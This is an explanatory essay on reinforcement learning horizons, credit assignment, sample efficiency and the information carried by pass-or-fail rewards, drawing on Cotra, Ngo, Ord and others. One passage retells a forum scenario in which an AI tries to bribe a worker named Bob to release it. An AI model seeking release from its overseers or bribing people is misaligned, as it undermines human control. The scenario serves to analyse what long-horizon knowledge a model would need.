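# Sequential experience and sample efficiency in reinforcement learning: do they limit the path to general intelligence?

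## What are sequential experience and sample efficiency?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a system improves by trial and error. The system acts, receives a numerical score for the result, and changes so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more likely. Researchers have trained game-playing programs and robots this way, and more recently language models that write software and solve mathematical problems.

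Sequential experience is experience in which later events depend on earlier actions and later lessons build on earlier ones, so a learner can't split it up and study the pieces in any order without losing something. A learner is more sample-efficient if it needs less data to reach a given level of skill. Both ideas matter in a dispute about general intelligence in machines, because many valuable skills, such as running a company, seem to come only from years of connected experience with slow feedback. If machines need much more experience than people do, and this kind of experience accumulates only in real time, the time required might limit what they can learn.

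### The reinforcement learning loop

In the standard textbook of the field, Sutton and Barto define reinforcement learning as learning which action to take in which situation to maximise a numerical reward. The learner, or agent, observes its situation and picks an action. The environment, meaning everything outside the agent, responds with a new situation and a reward, and the loop repeats. The agent's rule for picking actions is its policy. In current systems the policy is a neural network, and training adjusts its weights, the very large set of numbers on which its behaviour depends.

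For an agent that repairs software, the situation is a bug report plus whatever files and error messages the agent has seen so far. Its actions include searching the code, editing a line and running a test. The reward stays at 0 until the agent declares itself finished. A program then runs the project's tests and gives a reward of 1 if they pass and 0 if they fail.

An episode is one attempt, from the bug report to the final tests. The environment then resets to the original faulty code, and the next episode starts with no trace of how the last one ended. A rollout is the record of an attempt that a model makes during training. NVIDIA's *Key Terminology*, a glossary for the company's training software, breaks the process into setting up an isolated copy of the task, letting the agent act until it is done, and scoring the attempt. Usage is loose, and OpenAI's *Part 1*, the opening chapter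 of an introductory course, treats "episode" and "rollout" as synonyms.

The horizon is the length of an episode, or the delay between an action and the feedback that shows how good the action was. Researchers can measure it in time, steps, or tokens (the words and word fragments that a language model reads and writes). *Training Long-Context, Multi-Turn Software Engineering Agents with Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives a horizon of dozens of steps for software repair, with hundreds of thousands of tokens for the agent to track. A mathematics problem is simpler in this respect because the model writes one answer, with no replies from the environment along the way.

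Distance in time enters the mathematics through the return, the total reward that the agent tries to maximise from step *t* onward:

G(t) = r(t) + γ·r(t+1) + γ²·r(t+2) + …

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1 and shrinks rewards that come later. In an example from Kevin Murphy's overview *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), with γ = 0.99, a reward of 1 is worth 0.86 now if it arrives after 15 steps and 0.84 if it arrives after 17. By the same formula, a reward of 1 that arrives after a thousand steps is worth about 0.00004. Murphy's rule of thumb is to set γ to 1 − 1/T for an agent that should look about T steps ahead. If the episode has a known end, as in a repair with a fixed limit on steps, the designer can set γ to 1, which removes discounting.

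An agent cannot tell from the final reward alone which of its actions mattered. Suppose the repair agent takes sixty steps, misreads an error message at step nine, and spends the remaining steps editing the wrong file. The tests fail, and the agent receives a single reward of 0 for all sixty steps, including the sensible ones. Credit assignment is the problem of working out which earlier actions caused a later success or failure. Sutton and Barto trace it to a 1961 paper by Marvin Minsky. *A Survey of Temporal Credit Assignment in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Pignatelli and Ferret, 2023) defines it as learning how much an action influences an outcome from a finite amount of experience. The limit on experience matters because an agent with unlimited attempts could average over all of them. *SWE-TRACE* (2026), which trains software agents, describes their task as a long-horizon credit-assignment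 problem and adds intermediate scores so that the final result is not the only signal.

An older remedy is the value function, a learned estimate of future reward from the present situation. If the estimate stands at 0.3 before the agent finds the faulty function and at 0.7 afterwards, the rise gives credit to the search that found it, well before any test runs. The basic update rule moves the old estimate part of the way toward the new one:

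V(s) ← V(s) + η·[r + γ·V(s′) − V(s)]

Here s is the situation before the action, s′ is the situation after it, and η sets the size of the correction. With η = 0.1, γ = 1 and no reward yet, the estimate rises from 0.3 to 0.34. But the agent must learn the estimate from experience too, and if the estimate is bad, credit goes to the wrong places.

### How a language model gets its skills

Current language models go through reinforcement learning after pretraining, in which they read a large body of text and learn to predict each next token. In an essay on the Dwarkesh Podcast site, Dwarkesh Patel points out that a model gets a correction on every token in pretraining, but may have to write tens of thousands of tokens in reinforcement learning before it receives a single reward.

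Pretraining text contains almost no records of agents at work, according to *Priming Base Models for Agentic Post-Training* (2026). This is one reason frontier developers now add a stage between pretraining and later training. In the paper's experiments, training one model on 500 billion extra tokens raised its score on SWE-bench Verified, a test built from real software bugs, from 60.7 to 64.5. The versions with and without the extra tokens were both fine-tuned in the same way, on worked examples of the desired behaviour.

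Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) trains a model on tasks whose results a program can check, and rewards the attempts that pass. *Tulu 3* (2024) introduced the term. It used a checking function to score the model's answers, replacing the second model trained on human preferences that was used in earlier practice. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide, recommends checkable rewards wherever they exist because they are cheap, consistent and harder to game, but notes that open-ended helpfulness mostly can't be checked this way.

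The RLVR stage of training has grown quickly. *Tulu 3* used about 10,000 prompts, according to Nathan Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025). *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026), NVIDIA's report on one of its open models, describes a single RLVR stage that covers software engineering, office work, web search, mathematics and more. The model makes 16 attempts, or rollouts, for each sample, each up to 48,000 tokens long at first and up to 64,000 later. If 4 of 16 attempts to fix a bug succeed, the pass rate is 25%, and training makes the choices in those four attempts more likely and the choices in the other twelve less likely.

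After training, the developer releases the model and the weights stop changing. Telling a chatbot that it did well does not change them, as Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* explains. When a chatbot seems to remember an earlier chat, the software has usually added saved notes to the model's input. Developers freeze the weights partly for practical reasons. *In-Cell Learning* (2026) observes that benchmark reports, safety reviews and outside approvals all refer to one exact set of weights, so they would no longer apply to a model that kept changing. Research on continual learning has produced methods for updating weights throughout use.

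A model with frozen weights can still adapt within a session by using whatever is in its input. Researchers call this in-context learning, and OpenAI demonstrated it with GPT-3 in 2020. Suppose the repair agent discovers that a project's tests fail unless a database is already running. It can act on that fact for the rest of the session, but it won't have the fact in a new session unless someone wrote it down and supplies the note. If training had put the fact into the weights, every later session would start with it. *Learning on the Job* (2026) studies agents that have to learn from feedback during use while their weights stay frozen.

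### Two meanings of "sequential"

Arguments about sequential experience often run two things together.

Experience can be sequential within a single long task, where later steps depend on earlier ones. The steps make sense only in order, and the consequences of an early choice show up late. For example, an agent repairing a program might change how the program stores dates, and forty steps later every report that reads those dates behaves differently.

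The other is a learner's whole life as one stream, in which lessons from different tasks build on each other. For example, an engineer who maintains the same system for five years can learn a great deal from an outage in the fourth year, but only if they remember why the team chose the system's design in the first year and what went wrong with the alternative.

Experience can be sequential within an episode without accumulating across episodes, and the reverse is also possible. An agent may work through a very long episode in which later steps depend on earlier ones, after which everything resets. A chess player may solve short, unrelated puzzles for years and still build up skill across them.

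Most training of current models does not follow a single stream of experience. In RLVR, sixteen copies of the agent can attempt the same bug at once, and none of them sees what the others found. Later steps in each attempt may depend heavily on earlier ones, but the sixteen attempts have no order. Pretraining goes further. Developers shuffle the documents, preserving order only within each one, so the model may read about the consequences of an event long before it reads about the event. The weights carry what was learned from one batch to the next, so even this kind of training has a history, but its tasks don't arise from earlier ones as the engineer's do.

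The founding algorithms of reinforcement learning updated the policy from each experience as it came and stored nothing, according to *An Analysis of Streaming Deep Reinforcement Learning for Adaptive Continual Learning* (2026). Once researchers combined these algorithms with large neural networks, they turned to replay buffers, which store past experience for repeated use, and later to many simulations running in parallel. They wanted to learn more from experience that was hard to collect, and they also found that networks learning from a raw stream were unstable. Nilaksh, Clavaud and colleagues (2026), in *Squeezing More from the Stream*, attribute part of the problem to the close resemblance between successive moments in a stream, which means that each new one adds little and the updates push the network in one direction. Elsayed, Lupu and Vasan (2024), in *Streaming Deep Reinforcement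 Learning Finally Works*, found that standard algorithms often failed to learn at all from a stream, but that their modified versions succeeded. The preference for shuffled and parallel data therefore began largely as an engineering decision, and it does not by itself show that an agent can learn nothing extra from a single stream.

How far a designer can avoid a continuous stream of experience depends on the task. Sutton and Barto use the example of balancing a pole on a moving cart, which one can treat as a series of separate attempts or as one task that never ends. Fixing a software bug offers a replayable environment, because engineers can copy the faulty code and reset it exactly. Thousands of attempts can then start from the same point, which is impossible when the task is running a company, because nobody can return a company to an earlier state.

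### What counts as a sample

Whether a method is "sample efficient" depends on what one counts as a sample. In reinforcement learning, this is usually an interaction with the environment. Murphy's overview calls a method sample inefficient if it needs very many interactions, and notes that this matters most when real interactions are expensive.

A computer can produce simulated interactions in bulk. *Accelerating Safe Reinforcement Learning with Massive Parallelism* (2026) ran about 8,000 simulated environments at once and reached rewards comparable to those of the standard set-up in much less time. This is useful to researchers who want faster training, however many simulated steps it takes, but not to someone training a physical robot without a simulator.

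Reducing the number of real interactions can also require more computation. Some agents learn a model of their environment and practise inside it, which lets them learn more from each real interaction. *Representation Learning Enables Scalable Multitask Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compared an agent of this kind with a simpler one, giving each a budget of 10 million steps. The simpler agent reached high scores in less wall-clock time because it spent no time on simulated practice.

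For language models, experience is usually counted in tokens, and the count depends on whether repeats are included. Training takes roughly 6 × N × D arithmetic operations, where N is the number of weights and D the number of tokens processed. *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) points out that the classical formulas for predicting a model's quality from N and D treat fresh and repeated tokens as equivalent. The difference between them is large when text is scarce. In *Pre-training under infinite compute*, Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025) held the text fixed at 200 million tokens and let computation grow. They trained on the same text many times, applied much stronger penalties against memorising it, and averaged the predictions of several separately trained models. By their estimate, the ordinary recipe would need 5.17 times as much text to match their best result. Eight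 models that each make 16 passes use 128 times the computation of one such model making a single pass, but the same number of fresh tokens.

This hypothetical example compares the counts for two software agents that reach the same level of skill. Each attempt produces 100,000 tokens. Agent A works on a company's live system and trains on each record 400 times. Agent B practises mostly in resettable copies of the system and trains on each record once.

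| What one counts | Agent A | Agent B | Needs less |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attempts on the live system | 500 | 20 | B |
| Attempts in resettable copies | 0 | 100,000 | A |
| Fresh tokens | 50 million | 10 billion | A |
| Tokens processed in training, repeats included | 20 billion | 10 billion | B |

We can't say which agent is more sample efficient without specifying which row of the table we are comparing. The same is true of comparisons between people and machines, where the reported gaps are large.

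### The questions in dispute

*The scale problem in AI*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, raises the worry that episode length might limit what a model can learn. A model that trains on 15-second episodes may learn how objects collide, but it probably will not learn how people organise in long-term politics. Longer episodes would help, but a year-long episode presumably takes about a year to collect. It therefore matters a great deal whether skill at short tasks carries over to long ones.

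Patel's essay uses a founder starting another company as an example of how human specialists learn. Whether the last company succeeded is a single yes or no, but the founder has clearly learned much more than that from running it. People seem to learn mostly from something other than the final result, and it matters how much data that takes and whether a machine could use the same source.

It is unclear whether non-sequential learning is enough for general intelligence. Text contains the conclusions of people who learned from long sequences of experience, and simulators and parallel copies of a system can supply more attempts than a person could make in a lifetime. Together, these sources may provide what a person learns over a long career, but some skills may require learning from one continuous stream of experience.

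## Why might training on short tasks fail to produce skill at long ones?

An agent that learns from short episodes gets no direct correction on anything that takes longer than those episodes. *The scale problem in AI*, which was on LessWrong by May 2022, raises this concern. Training adjusts the agent's model of its surroundings until it predicts episodes of a fixed length well, but does little to improve its predictions over longer spans.

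Suppose customers' trust in a company falls by 1% a month. In a fifteen-minute episode it falls by about 0.0003%, far too little to notice. After five years it has fallen by 45%.

Episode length matters less if the agent can see everything that affects the outcome, because it can then predict the long run by stringing short steps together, as astronomers do when they calculate eclipses centuries ahead. People are harder to predict this way because their plans and loyalties are mostly hidden. According to the essay, an AI trained only on fifteen-minute episodes might be persuasive in conversation and know to avoid obvious lies, but it couldn't predict when people would later conspire against it. The author didn't think the time needed to collect longer episodes was holding developers back yet.

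### Effective horizon length

*Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (Cotra, 2020) quantifies a related idea as part of its estimate of how much computation it would take to train transformative AI (TAI), which it defines roughly as AI that makes the economy grow ten times as fast. One input to the estimate is the effective horizon length, which is the amount of data a model must process, on average, before one can tell with a given confidence whether a small change to the model made it better or worse.

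The effective horizon is often different from the length of an episode. *Beyond The Last Horizon* (2025), a post by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, quotes Cotra's list of things that lengthen the effective horizon, including rare or noisy rewards, consequences that take a long time to play out, luck, and situations that seldom come up but matter a great deal. For example, suppose a change to the model raises its win rate from 50% to 51% in a one-minute game that depends heavily on luck. It takes roughly 10,000 games to see the difference clearly, so the effective horizon is about a week.

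The horizon enters Cotra's formula as a multiplier:

Training computation = F × H × K·P^α

F is the number of arithmetic operations the model performs per subjective second, meaning a second of activity at human speed. H is the effective horizon length in subjective seconds, and P is the number of weights. Training requires K·P^α samples, each one effective horizon long, where K and α are constants that describe how the amount of data needed grows with model size.

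Cotra gives the example of a small model that learns to pick up new video games as quickly as a person does. The model has 3 billion weights and performs 10¹¹ operations per subjective second, and the horizon is one hour. With K = 1,700 and α = 0.8, it needs about 65 billion hour-long samples. That comes to about 2 × 10²⁵ operations, or $200 million at the price Cotra assumed for 2020. With a one-second horizon and everything else unchanged, training would cost about $65,000.

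For transformative AI, Cotra considered everything from one second to several years plausible, and called the horizon the biggest source of uncertainty in the estimate. The report splits the range into three hypotheses, with all times in subjective units:

| Hypothesis | Range of horizons | Median horizon | Median training computation (operations) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 1 second to 17 minutes | 32 seconds | 10³¹ |
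| Medium | 17 minutes to 1.7 weeks | 8.8 hours | 3 × 10³⁴ |
| Long | 1.7 weeks to 32 years | 1 year | 10³⁸ |

The case for long horizons rests on an argument about evolution. Cotra thought that a transformative model would have to learn new skills about as efficiently as a person, and that researchers probably couldn't design such a learning procedure by hand, so they would have to train a model until it became good at learning. Natural selection seems to have done something similar to animals, with each animal's success depending on a lifetime of months or years. It might therefore take about that long to tell which of two similar models learns better.

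A task also mixes skills with different horizons, and the average horizon depends heavily on the mixture. In one of Cotra's models, a fraction q of the training data goes to the shortest skills, a fraction q of what remains goes to skills ten times longer, and so on up to 32 years. The effective horizon is 15 minutes if q is 0.8 and 4.4 years if q is 0.2. Nobody knows what q is, or whether this is the right way to describe the mixture.

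*Revisiting the Horizon Length Hypothesis* tentatively concludes that the hypothesis can't be used in practice to estimate how much computation transformative AI needs. The horizon is hard to measure, and training methods that start with easy tasks and move to harder ones save computation in ways the formula doesn't account for. The formula also leaves out the computation needed to run the environment. *A concern about the evolutionary anchor* questions this omission, which could matter if the environment is a simulated company with thousands of simulated customers.

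Events since 2020 don't settle the matter either. Cotra's median date for general AI was 2050, according to *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025). Astral Codex Ten's retrospective *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026) reports that Cotra underestimated the yearly growth in effective compute, which is computing power adjusted for better algorithms. So if general AI arrives earlier than Cotra predicted, the reason could be that effective compute grew faster, even if training on long tasks takes as much compute as Cotra feared.

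*Clarifying and predicting AGI* (Ngo, 2023) measures capability by time. Ngo calls a system a t-AGI if it beats most human experts on most cognitive tasks when the experts have time t. A one-minute AGI would have to beat most experts at answering questions about a short passage, a one-day AGI at negotiating business deals, and a one-month AGI at founding a startup. Ngo assumes that long tasks are harder for AI, for reasons that overlap with Cotra's: long tasks take more computation to train on, and they take more real time, so developers can gather fewer examples. Ngo adds that the longer an episode runs, the further a language model gets from the situations in its training.

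### How long would the training take?

Cotra's formula counts operations, and a developer with more computers can perform more of them at once. Calendar time is a separate constraint. Suppose a learner needs 1,000 successive updates to its weights and must finish a new episode before each one. Training would take about 42 days if each episode lasted an hour, and 1,000 years if each lasted a year. Running a million copies in parallel would make each update more reliable, because it would draw on a million episodes, but each update would still have to wait a year for those episodes to end.

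The result depends heavily on the assumptions. If the extra copies make each update so informative that ten updates are enough, training on one-year episodes would take ten years, which is slow for a technology company but no longer implausible.

Running the episodes faster than real time helps more. At 1,000 times normal speed, a year-long episode takes just under nine hours, and 1,000 updates take one year. Cotra expected long-horizon training to need something like this. A model might spend a few subjective years on a theorem or a novel in a few hours of real time, with people involved in only a tiny part of the data. But if the task is to run a real company, the customers and employees will still respond at their usual speed.

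For the same reason, the time a person needs for a task can be a misleading measure of its length. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, measures how long a task a model can complete. Kwa explains in *Thomas Kwa's Shortform* that METR's figures give the amount of human labour a model can replace with a 50% success rate, and that the model usually finishes much sooner than the person would. Programming work that takes a person a month might therefore make a training episode of a few hours, but a month-long trial of a new price still takes a month because most of that time is spent waiting for buyers.

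The learner may also be able to update before the episode ends. With a value function, an agent running a company could update every day on whether its prospects seem to have improved, and make 1,000 updates in under three years. But for the first year, it would have no final result to check those estimates against. It might learn to please its largest client every day and discover only in the eleventh month that the client was about to go bankrupt.

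Developers could also stagger the episodes by starting a new group of copies every day. After the first year, one group would finish each day, and the thousandth update would arrive after about 3.7 years instead of 1,000. But each finished episode would show how the agent behaved a year earlier, before the latest year of updates. If each episode must apply the lessons of the previous one from start to finish, only three episodes fit in the 3.7 years. Whether this matters depends on how much each lesson builds on the last.

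Most of the premises behind these figures apply only to a particular training method, and a better method could relax any of them. They include the need for 1,000 updates, the rule that learning waits until an episode ends, and Cotra's assumption that computation rises in proportion to the horizon. Two others hold for every method. If the result of an action takes a year to appear and nobody can speed up the environment, no learner can observe that result sooner. And if some factor never varies noticeably in the data, a learner can't work out its effect from those data. It has to get that knowledge from other data or from built-in assumptions. *The scale problem in AI* attributes people's advantage to expectations that evolution has shaped over periods longer than a lifetime.

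### Can skill at short tasks stretch to long ones?

Text is the most obvious source of other data. *The scale problem in AI* grants that GPT-3 was fairly good at long-timescale problems, because it learned from descriptions in which humans had already picked out the factors that matter. A history book covers a century of politics in a few hours of reading. One commenter on the essay concludes that a capable AI could learn about political change by reading, without years of personal experience.

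Text helps less where nobody has written down the relevant knowledge. A commenter on Ngo's post recalls spending a month or two designing an unusual lidar, a sensor that measures distance with laser light. By the end, the commenter could answer a new question about the design almost instantly, using concepts developed during the work that had no close equivalent on the internet. Ngo replied that most human knowledge is on the internet, so finding such cases would require picking questions selectively, and that the lidar research itself counts as a one-month task. Ngo seems right about how to classify the task, but the example still shows why a system might answer nearly every question about existing fields and yet struggle to build up an understanding of a new device.

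People can also pass on long-run knowledge through the reward. Cotra compares this to raising children, who brush their teeth because adults approve, long before they could notice the effect on their teeth. If overseers know which actions tend to work out, they can reward those actions at once, and the model can learn from short episodes. This works only as far as the overseers' own understanding goes, so they can't, for example, reward good judgement about a market that none of them understands.

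A different objection is that long tasks mostly consist of short ones. *The scale problem in AI* gives the example of a train ride, which a model could understand from many brief facts, such as that passengers move with the vehicle they are in. AI Futures Project makes a similar point about Mark Zuckerberg. He needed to write software, raise money and hire people, and to know how to learn new skills and when to use each one, but he didn't need one special skill for building a company over twenty years. If those general abilities work for tasks of any length, going from one-year tasks to much longer ones might require less new skill than going from one-second tasks to one-day tasks.

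*Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines* lists some of the abilities that an agent uses repeatedly in a long task: making and revising plans, sensing which directions are promising, breaking up tasks, and noticing mistakes. Improving any of them should therefore help more as tasks get longer. These abilities may also be simple enough to need little long-horizon training. Cotra gives an artificial example in which an agent must learn to control a complicated body, which it can practise one step at a time, and must also discover that walking left for 10,000 steps earns a reward. If it needs a million one-step samples for the first skill and ten 10,000-step samples for the second, the average sample is only 1.1 steps long, even though the whole task takes 10,000 steps.

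How much this helps depends on whether long-range skill really is simple. According to Cotra, OpenAI's system for the video game Dota 2 trained with a horizon of about two minutes, though games last about twenty. It beat strong human players largely because it was so good at fast combat, while its strategy over the whole game was mediocre. Training with a short horizon was therefore enough to win, but this is weaker evidence that the system learned long-range strategy. The same balance of abilities might fail in a business where tactical skill can't make up for entering the wrong market.

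Ngo thinks that projects longer than a year can almost always be divided into parts that don't require knowledge of the whole. One commenter objects that gaining expertise in a field, such as surgery, takes people longer than a year. This seems harder to divide, because a hundred students with one month of surgical training each can't together do the work of one surgeon.

These disagreements greatly affect estimates of how much computation training would need. Another commenter on Ngo's post expects developers to train mostly on shorter tasks and then fine-tune a little on longer ones. The commenter estimates that this would take around 10²⁹ operations, and thinks that people who expect a great deal of long-horizon training have something like 10³⁶ in mind, ten million times as much.

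Even an agent with very short episodes has some reason to learn about long periods, because long-term concerns affect how the people around it behave. In a scenario from the comments on *The scale problem in AI*, an AI wants a worker called Bob to release it within seven minutes. Whether Bob accepts a bribe depends on whether he hates his job and plans to quit in three months, so the AI benefits from understanding his long-term plans even though it has none itself.

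However, an incentive to learn something doesn't supply the evidence needed to learn it. The essay's author asked how the AI would find out why people go to work, and the commenter conceded that this would be difficult without human media such as stories. Understanding long periods is also different from planning over them. If an agent plans by searching through a learned model of the world, its designer can set it to search further ahead, and its plans will be good if the model stays accurate that far. An agent that learned its habits directly from reward has no search depth to increase.

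In a reply to the essay, Gwern Branwen, a writer on AI, questions whether longer tasks are harder, since an agent with more time can hire help, try several solutions, or recover from an error. If an agent has a 1% chance at each step of making a mistake that ruins the task unless repaired, and it never repairs any, it has about a 0.004% chance of getting through 1,000 steps. If it notices and repairs nine out of ten of those mistakes, its chance rises to about 37%. But an agent can only recover from mistakes that it notices in time and can undo. A company can usually notice and reverse a bad hire, but if it has spent its money on the wrong factory, it may not get another attempt. The essay's author agreed that nobody should rely on AI being bad at long tasks, but still thought the difficulty was worth watching.

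Unusual events are also more likely during long tasks. A recession will probably occur during a ten-year plan, but an agent trained only on short episodes may never have seen one. If a shock comes once a decade, a one-week episode has about a 1 in 520 chance of including it. Running 520 copies in the same week doesn't solve this, because they share one economy, so either all of them experience the shock or none do.

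One reply is that AI may have an advantage over people in preparing for rare events. People are bad at this too, and a model can be trained on centuries of market data, including crashes that no living trader went through. This seems convincing for events that resemble past ones. Another commenter gives war as a counterexample, since generals study past wars and still make new mistakes, partly because their opponents adapt.

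### Would very long problems teach judgement?

If short tasks don't teach everything, developers might train models directly on long ones. A model that had to prove theorems that would take a mathematician months would have to decide which smaller results, or lemmas, are worth proving along the way. A model that practises on a ready-made list of lemmas doesn't make that choice, because whoever wrote the list already has. On this view, long problems would teach judgement indirectly, even though the reward depends only on whether the final proof is correct.

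Sceptics reply that such training would never get started, because RLVR needs some attempts to succeed. More attempts don't help if the model has no chance of solving the problem. Even if it succeeds once in a million attempts, and each attempt is a million tokens long, it must write a trillion tokens on average to find one success.

A curriculum, meaning a sequence of tasks that gradually get harder, can improve these odds. If a model has a 20% chance of completing each stage of an eight-stage problem, it completes all eight about once in 390,000 attempts. If practice on shorter problems raises the chance for each stage to 80%, it succeeds about once in six, and training on the full problem becomes practical. Developers could then lengthen the problems again. If they started at one hour and doubled the length every six months, they would reach one year in about six and a half years.

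This calculation assumes someone has divided the problem into eight stages. If the model has to find the stages itself, practice at completing them might leave its chance of success close to zero. Some sceptics also think RLVR mainly brings out abilities a model already has from pretraining, so they expect a curriculum to stop working once the problems require a new way of thinking. Their opponents can reply that even small models reach correct answers surprisingly often over thousands of attempts, which gives training something to reinforce well before a model is reliable.

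*Thane Ruthenis's Shortform* considers this question in light of a group of AI results in mathematics, including one on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids. Ruthenis describes these results as very laborious constructions that combine known pieces in predictable ways, and sees no new concepts in them. They are only part of what AI has produced in mathematics, so they can't show that new concepts are out of reach. Ruthenis also notes that no human had managed the Navier–Stokes construction despite a $1 million prize. This counts against the prediction that models would get lost in any sufficiently long and intricate problem. It is weaker evidence about where the skill came from, because a model could have learned to persist through a long construction from RLVR but learned which pieces to try from the mathematicians' work it read in pretraining.

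## How much can a learner get from one long attempt?

Training a model directly on long problems is slow, and it also provides little feedback for the amount of text the model writes. A pass or fail result carries at most one bit of information, whether the model wrote ten tokens or a million. Even so, reinforcement learning often improves language models within a few hundred updates.

### Bits per token

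Information theory measures information in bits. The answer to a yes-or-no question gives one bit if both answers were equally likely beforehand, and less if one was more likely. Toby Ord uses this measure to compare pretraining with RLVR in *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2025).

Pretraining reveals one token at a time. GPT-3's vocabulary had about 50,000 tokens, so a model that knows nothing about language, and treats every token as equally likely, can get up to log₂(50,000) ≈ 15.6 bits from each one. Knowing how common each token is brings this down to about 11 bits, and Ord puts it at about 3 bits for most of pretraining, when the model can already guess much of what comes next.

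As a check, Ord divides GPT-4's storage by its training data. About 10¹² weights can hold roughly 3 × 10¹³ bits, and the training text was about 10¹³ tokens, which again gives 3 bits per token. This supports the estimate only loosely, since a model needn't fill all its storage.

A pass-or-fail reward gives at most one bit of information per attempt. DeepSeek-R1, an open reasoning model, generated about 12,000 tokens per problem on AIME, an American school mathematics competition. If we round that to 10,000, the reward supplies at most 0.0001 bits per token, about 30,000 times less than late pretraining. The gap is wider for agents. Ord guesses that OpenAI's o3 generated about a million tokens on tasks that take people an hour and a half, so training on such tasks would supply less than a millionth of a bit per token. An agent that spent a month on each project would get at most one bit of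 information per month from this kind of reward.

Processing a token takes about the same number of arithmetic operations in reinforcement learning as in pretraining, so the gap per operation is about as large as the gap per token. The gap per dollar is probably larger, because a model has to write its attempts one token at a time but can process a whole pretraining document at once.

Ord calls these figures ceilings because a model may absorb much less than it receives. A reward that grades partial success could carry more than one bit, although Ord doubts that a model could extract more than a few useful bits from it. Bits also differ in value, and those that record the exact wording of a hasty comment on a discussion board are worth very little.

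The count also leaves out information outside the reward, such as the thousands of messages and invoices an agent reads while running a company for a year. Standard RLVR doesn't train the model to predict any of this, though some methods turn such feedback into a denser training signal.

### Pass rate and information

Attempt length is only half of the calculation. The full version is:

bits per FLOP = samples per FLOP × bits per sample

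A FLOP is one arithmetic operation, and a sample is either one token of text or one complete attempt. Longer attempts reduce the first factor. The second depends on the pass rate, *p*. To keep things simple, let the answer be a single token. If someone shows the model the right answer, to which it had given probability *p*, it gains −log₂ *p* bits. If it hears only whether its own answer was right, it gains on average

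H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

| Pass rate | Bits from seeing the answer, −log₂ p | Bits from pass or fail, H(p) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.00001 | 16.6 | 0.0002 |
| 0.001 | 10.0 | 0.011 |
| 0.1 | 3.3 | 0.47 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.9 | 0.15 | 0.47 |

At a pass rate of 1 in 1,000, seeing the answer gives almost 900 times as much information as the reward does. At 50% the two give the same amount, and above 50% the reward seems to give more.

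That last result can't be right, because anyone who sees the correct answer also knows whether the model's guess matched it. The mistake is comparing the middle column, which gives the surprise when one particular answer turns out to be correct, with the right-hand column, which is an average over passing and failing. Suppose a question has only two possible answers, yes and no, and the model thinks yes is 90% likely. If it says yes and is told that it was wrong, it knows the answer is no. Pass-or-fail feedback therefore gives it the same information as seeing the answer, and both give 0.47 bits on average.

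When there are more than two possible answers, learning that one is wrong doesn't reveal which of the others is right. If there are 1,000 equally likely answers, seeing the right one gives 10 bits and a pass or fail gives 0.011, as in the table. So the gap comes from the number of ways to be wrong, and a low pass rate alone doesn't create it. A long piece of work can go wrong in an enormous number of ways, so correcting the formula does little to narrow the gap there. But long work can also go right in many ways, and many of the bits in a worked solution identify which one its author chose.

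It is less clear how much of training takes place at low pass rates. If every tenfold improvement in the pass rate takes the same amount of computation, a model that starts at 1 in 100,000 spends four-fifths of its training below 10%. Critics object that the known scaling laws describe prediction error, which needn't translate into pass rates this way. Developers can avoid the lowest pass rates by pretraining for longer or choosing easier tasks. A game-playing program that competes against a copy of itself automatically wins about half the time.

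Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, found that the choice of tasks matters in practice. They trained a model with 8 billion weights on mathematics problems, with 16 attempts at each. Its final pass rate was higher when they left out problems on which all 16 attempts had the same result, and also when they permanently dropped problems it passed at least 90% of the time.

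Retiring easy problems has a drawback, though. Ord points out that many uses need a success rate above 99%. At 99%, each attempt gives only about 0.08 bits, so turning a fairly good agent into a reliable one may take many more attempts than the early progress suggests.

### Why longer attempts give noisier updates

Even the one bit is hard to use well. The common training methods estimate a policy gradient, which is the direction in which to change the weights so that the average reward rises fastest. For an attempt with actions a₁ to a_T, in situations s₁ to s_T, and a single final reward R, the estimate is

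ĝ = R × [∇ log π(a₁ | s₁) + ∇ log π(a₂ | s₂) + … + ∇ log π(a_T | s_T)]

Here π(a | s) is the probability that the policy picks action *a* in situation *s*, and each ∇ log π term is the direction that makes the chosen action more likely. Training on a successful attempt therefore makes every action in it more likely, including the mistakes. The method still works on average because useful actions appear more often in successful attempts than in failed ones.

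But a single estimate can be far off, because the policy picks its actions partly at random, which makes every term in the bracket partly random too. *The Optimal Token Baseline* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2026) compares the sum of these terms to a random walk, which tends to move further from its starting point the longer it goes on. The variance of the estimate, or its average squared error, grows roughly in proportion to T.

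Suppose that only one action decides whether an attempt succeeds. That action contributes the same amount to the update however long the attempt is, but the combined noise from the other actions grows with the square root of the number of steps. An attempt of 1,000 steps therefore has about three times as much noise as one of 100 steps. Averaging over *n* attempts divides the noise by √n, so the model needs about ten times as many attempts for an equally good update. Each attempt is also ten times as long, so the model needs about a hundred times as many steps in total.

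Wei, Pu and colleagues (2026) prove in *To Critic Or Not To Critic* that the variance grows at most in proportion to the horizon if the final reward lies between 0 and 1 and no single term is too large. They also measured the noise in two simulated control tasks, a swinging pendulum and a running robot, giving the reward only at the end. Their measure is roughly the number of attempts at which signal and noise are equally strong. When they made the episodes 40 times as long, going from 5 steps to 200, this number rose about 41-fold for the pendulum (from 13 to 533) and 28-fold for the robot (from 144 to 4,032). The networks were small, and the team's experiments with language models didn't isolate the effect of length. However, *From Outcomes to Actions* (2026) attributes the instability of language agents in long interactions to the same kind of noise.

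Comparing attempts with each other removes some of the noise. In group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which DeepSeek introduced in 2024, the model makes several attempts at the same problem, and the training program replaces each reward *r* with

A = (r − r̄) / σ

where r̄ is the group's average reward and σ is its standard deviation, a measure of how much the rewards vary. Take an easy problem that 15 of 16 attempts pass. With raw rewards, each of the 15 pushes the weights at full strength towards whatever it happened to do, and in such a small sample these pushes don't cancel out. Subtracting the average of 0.94 leaves each pass with a strength of 0.06 and the failure with −0.94. The failure, which was the surprising event, now counts fifteen times as much as any one pass.

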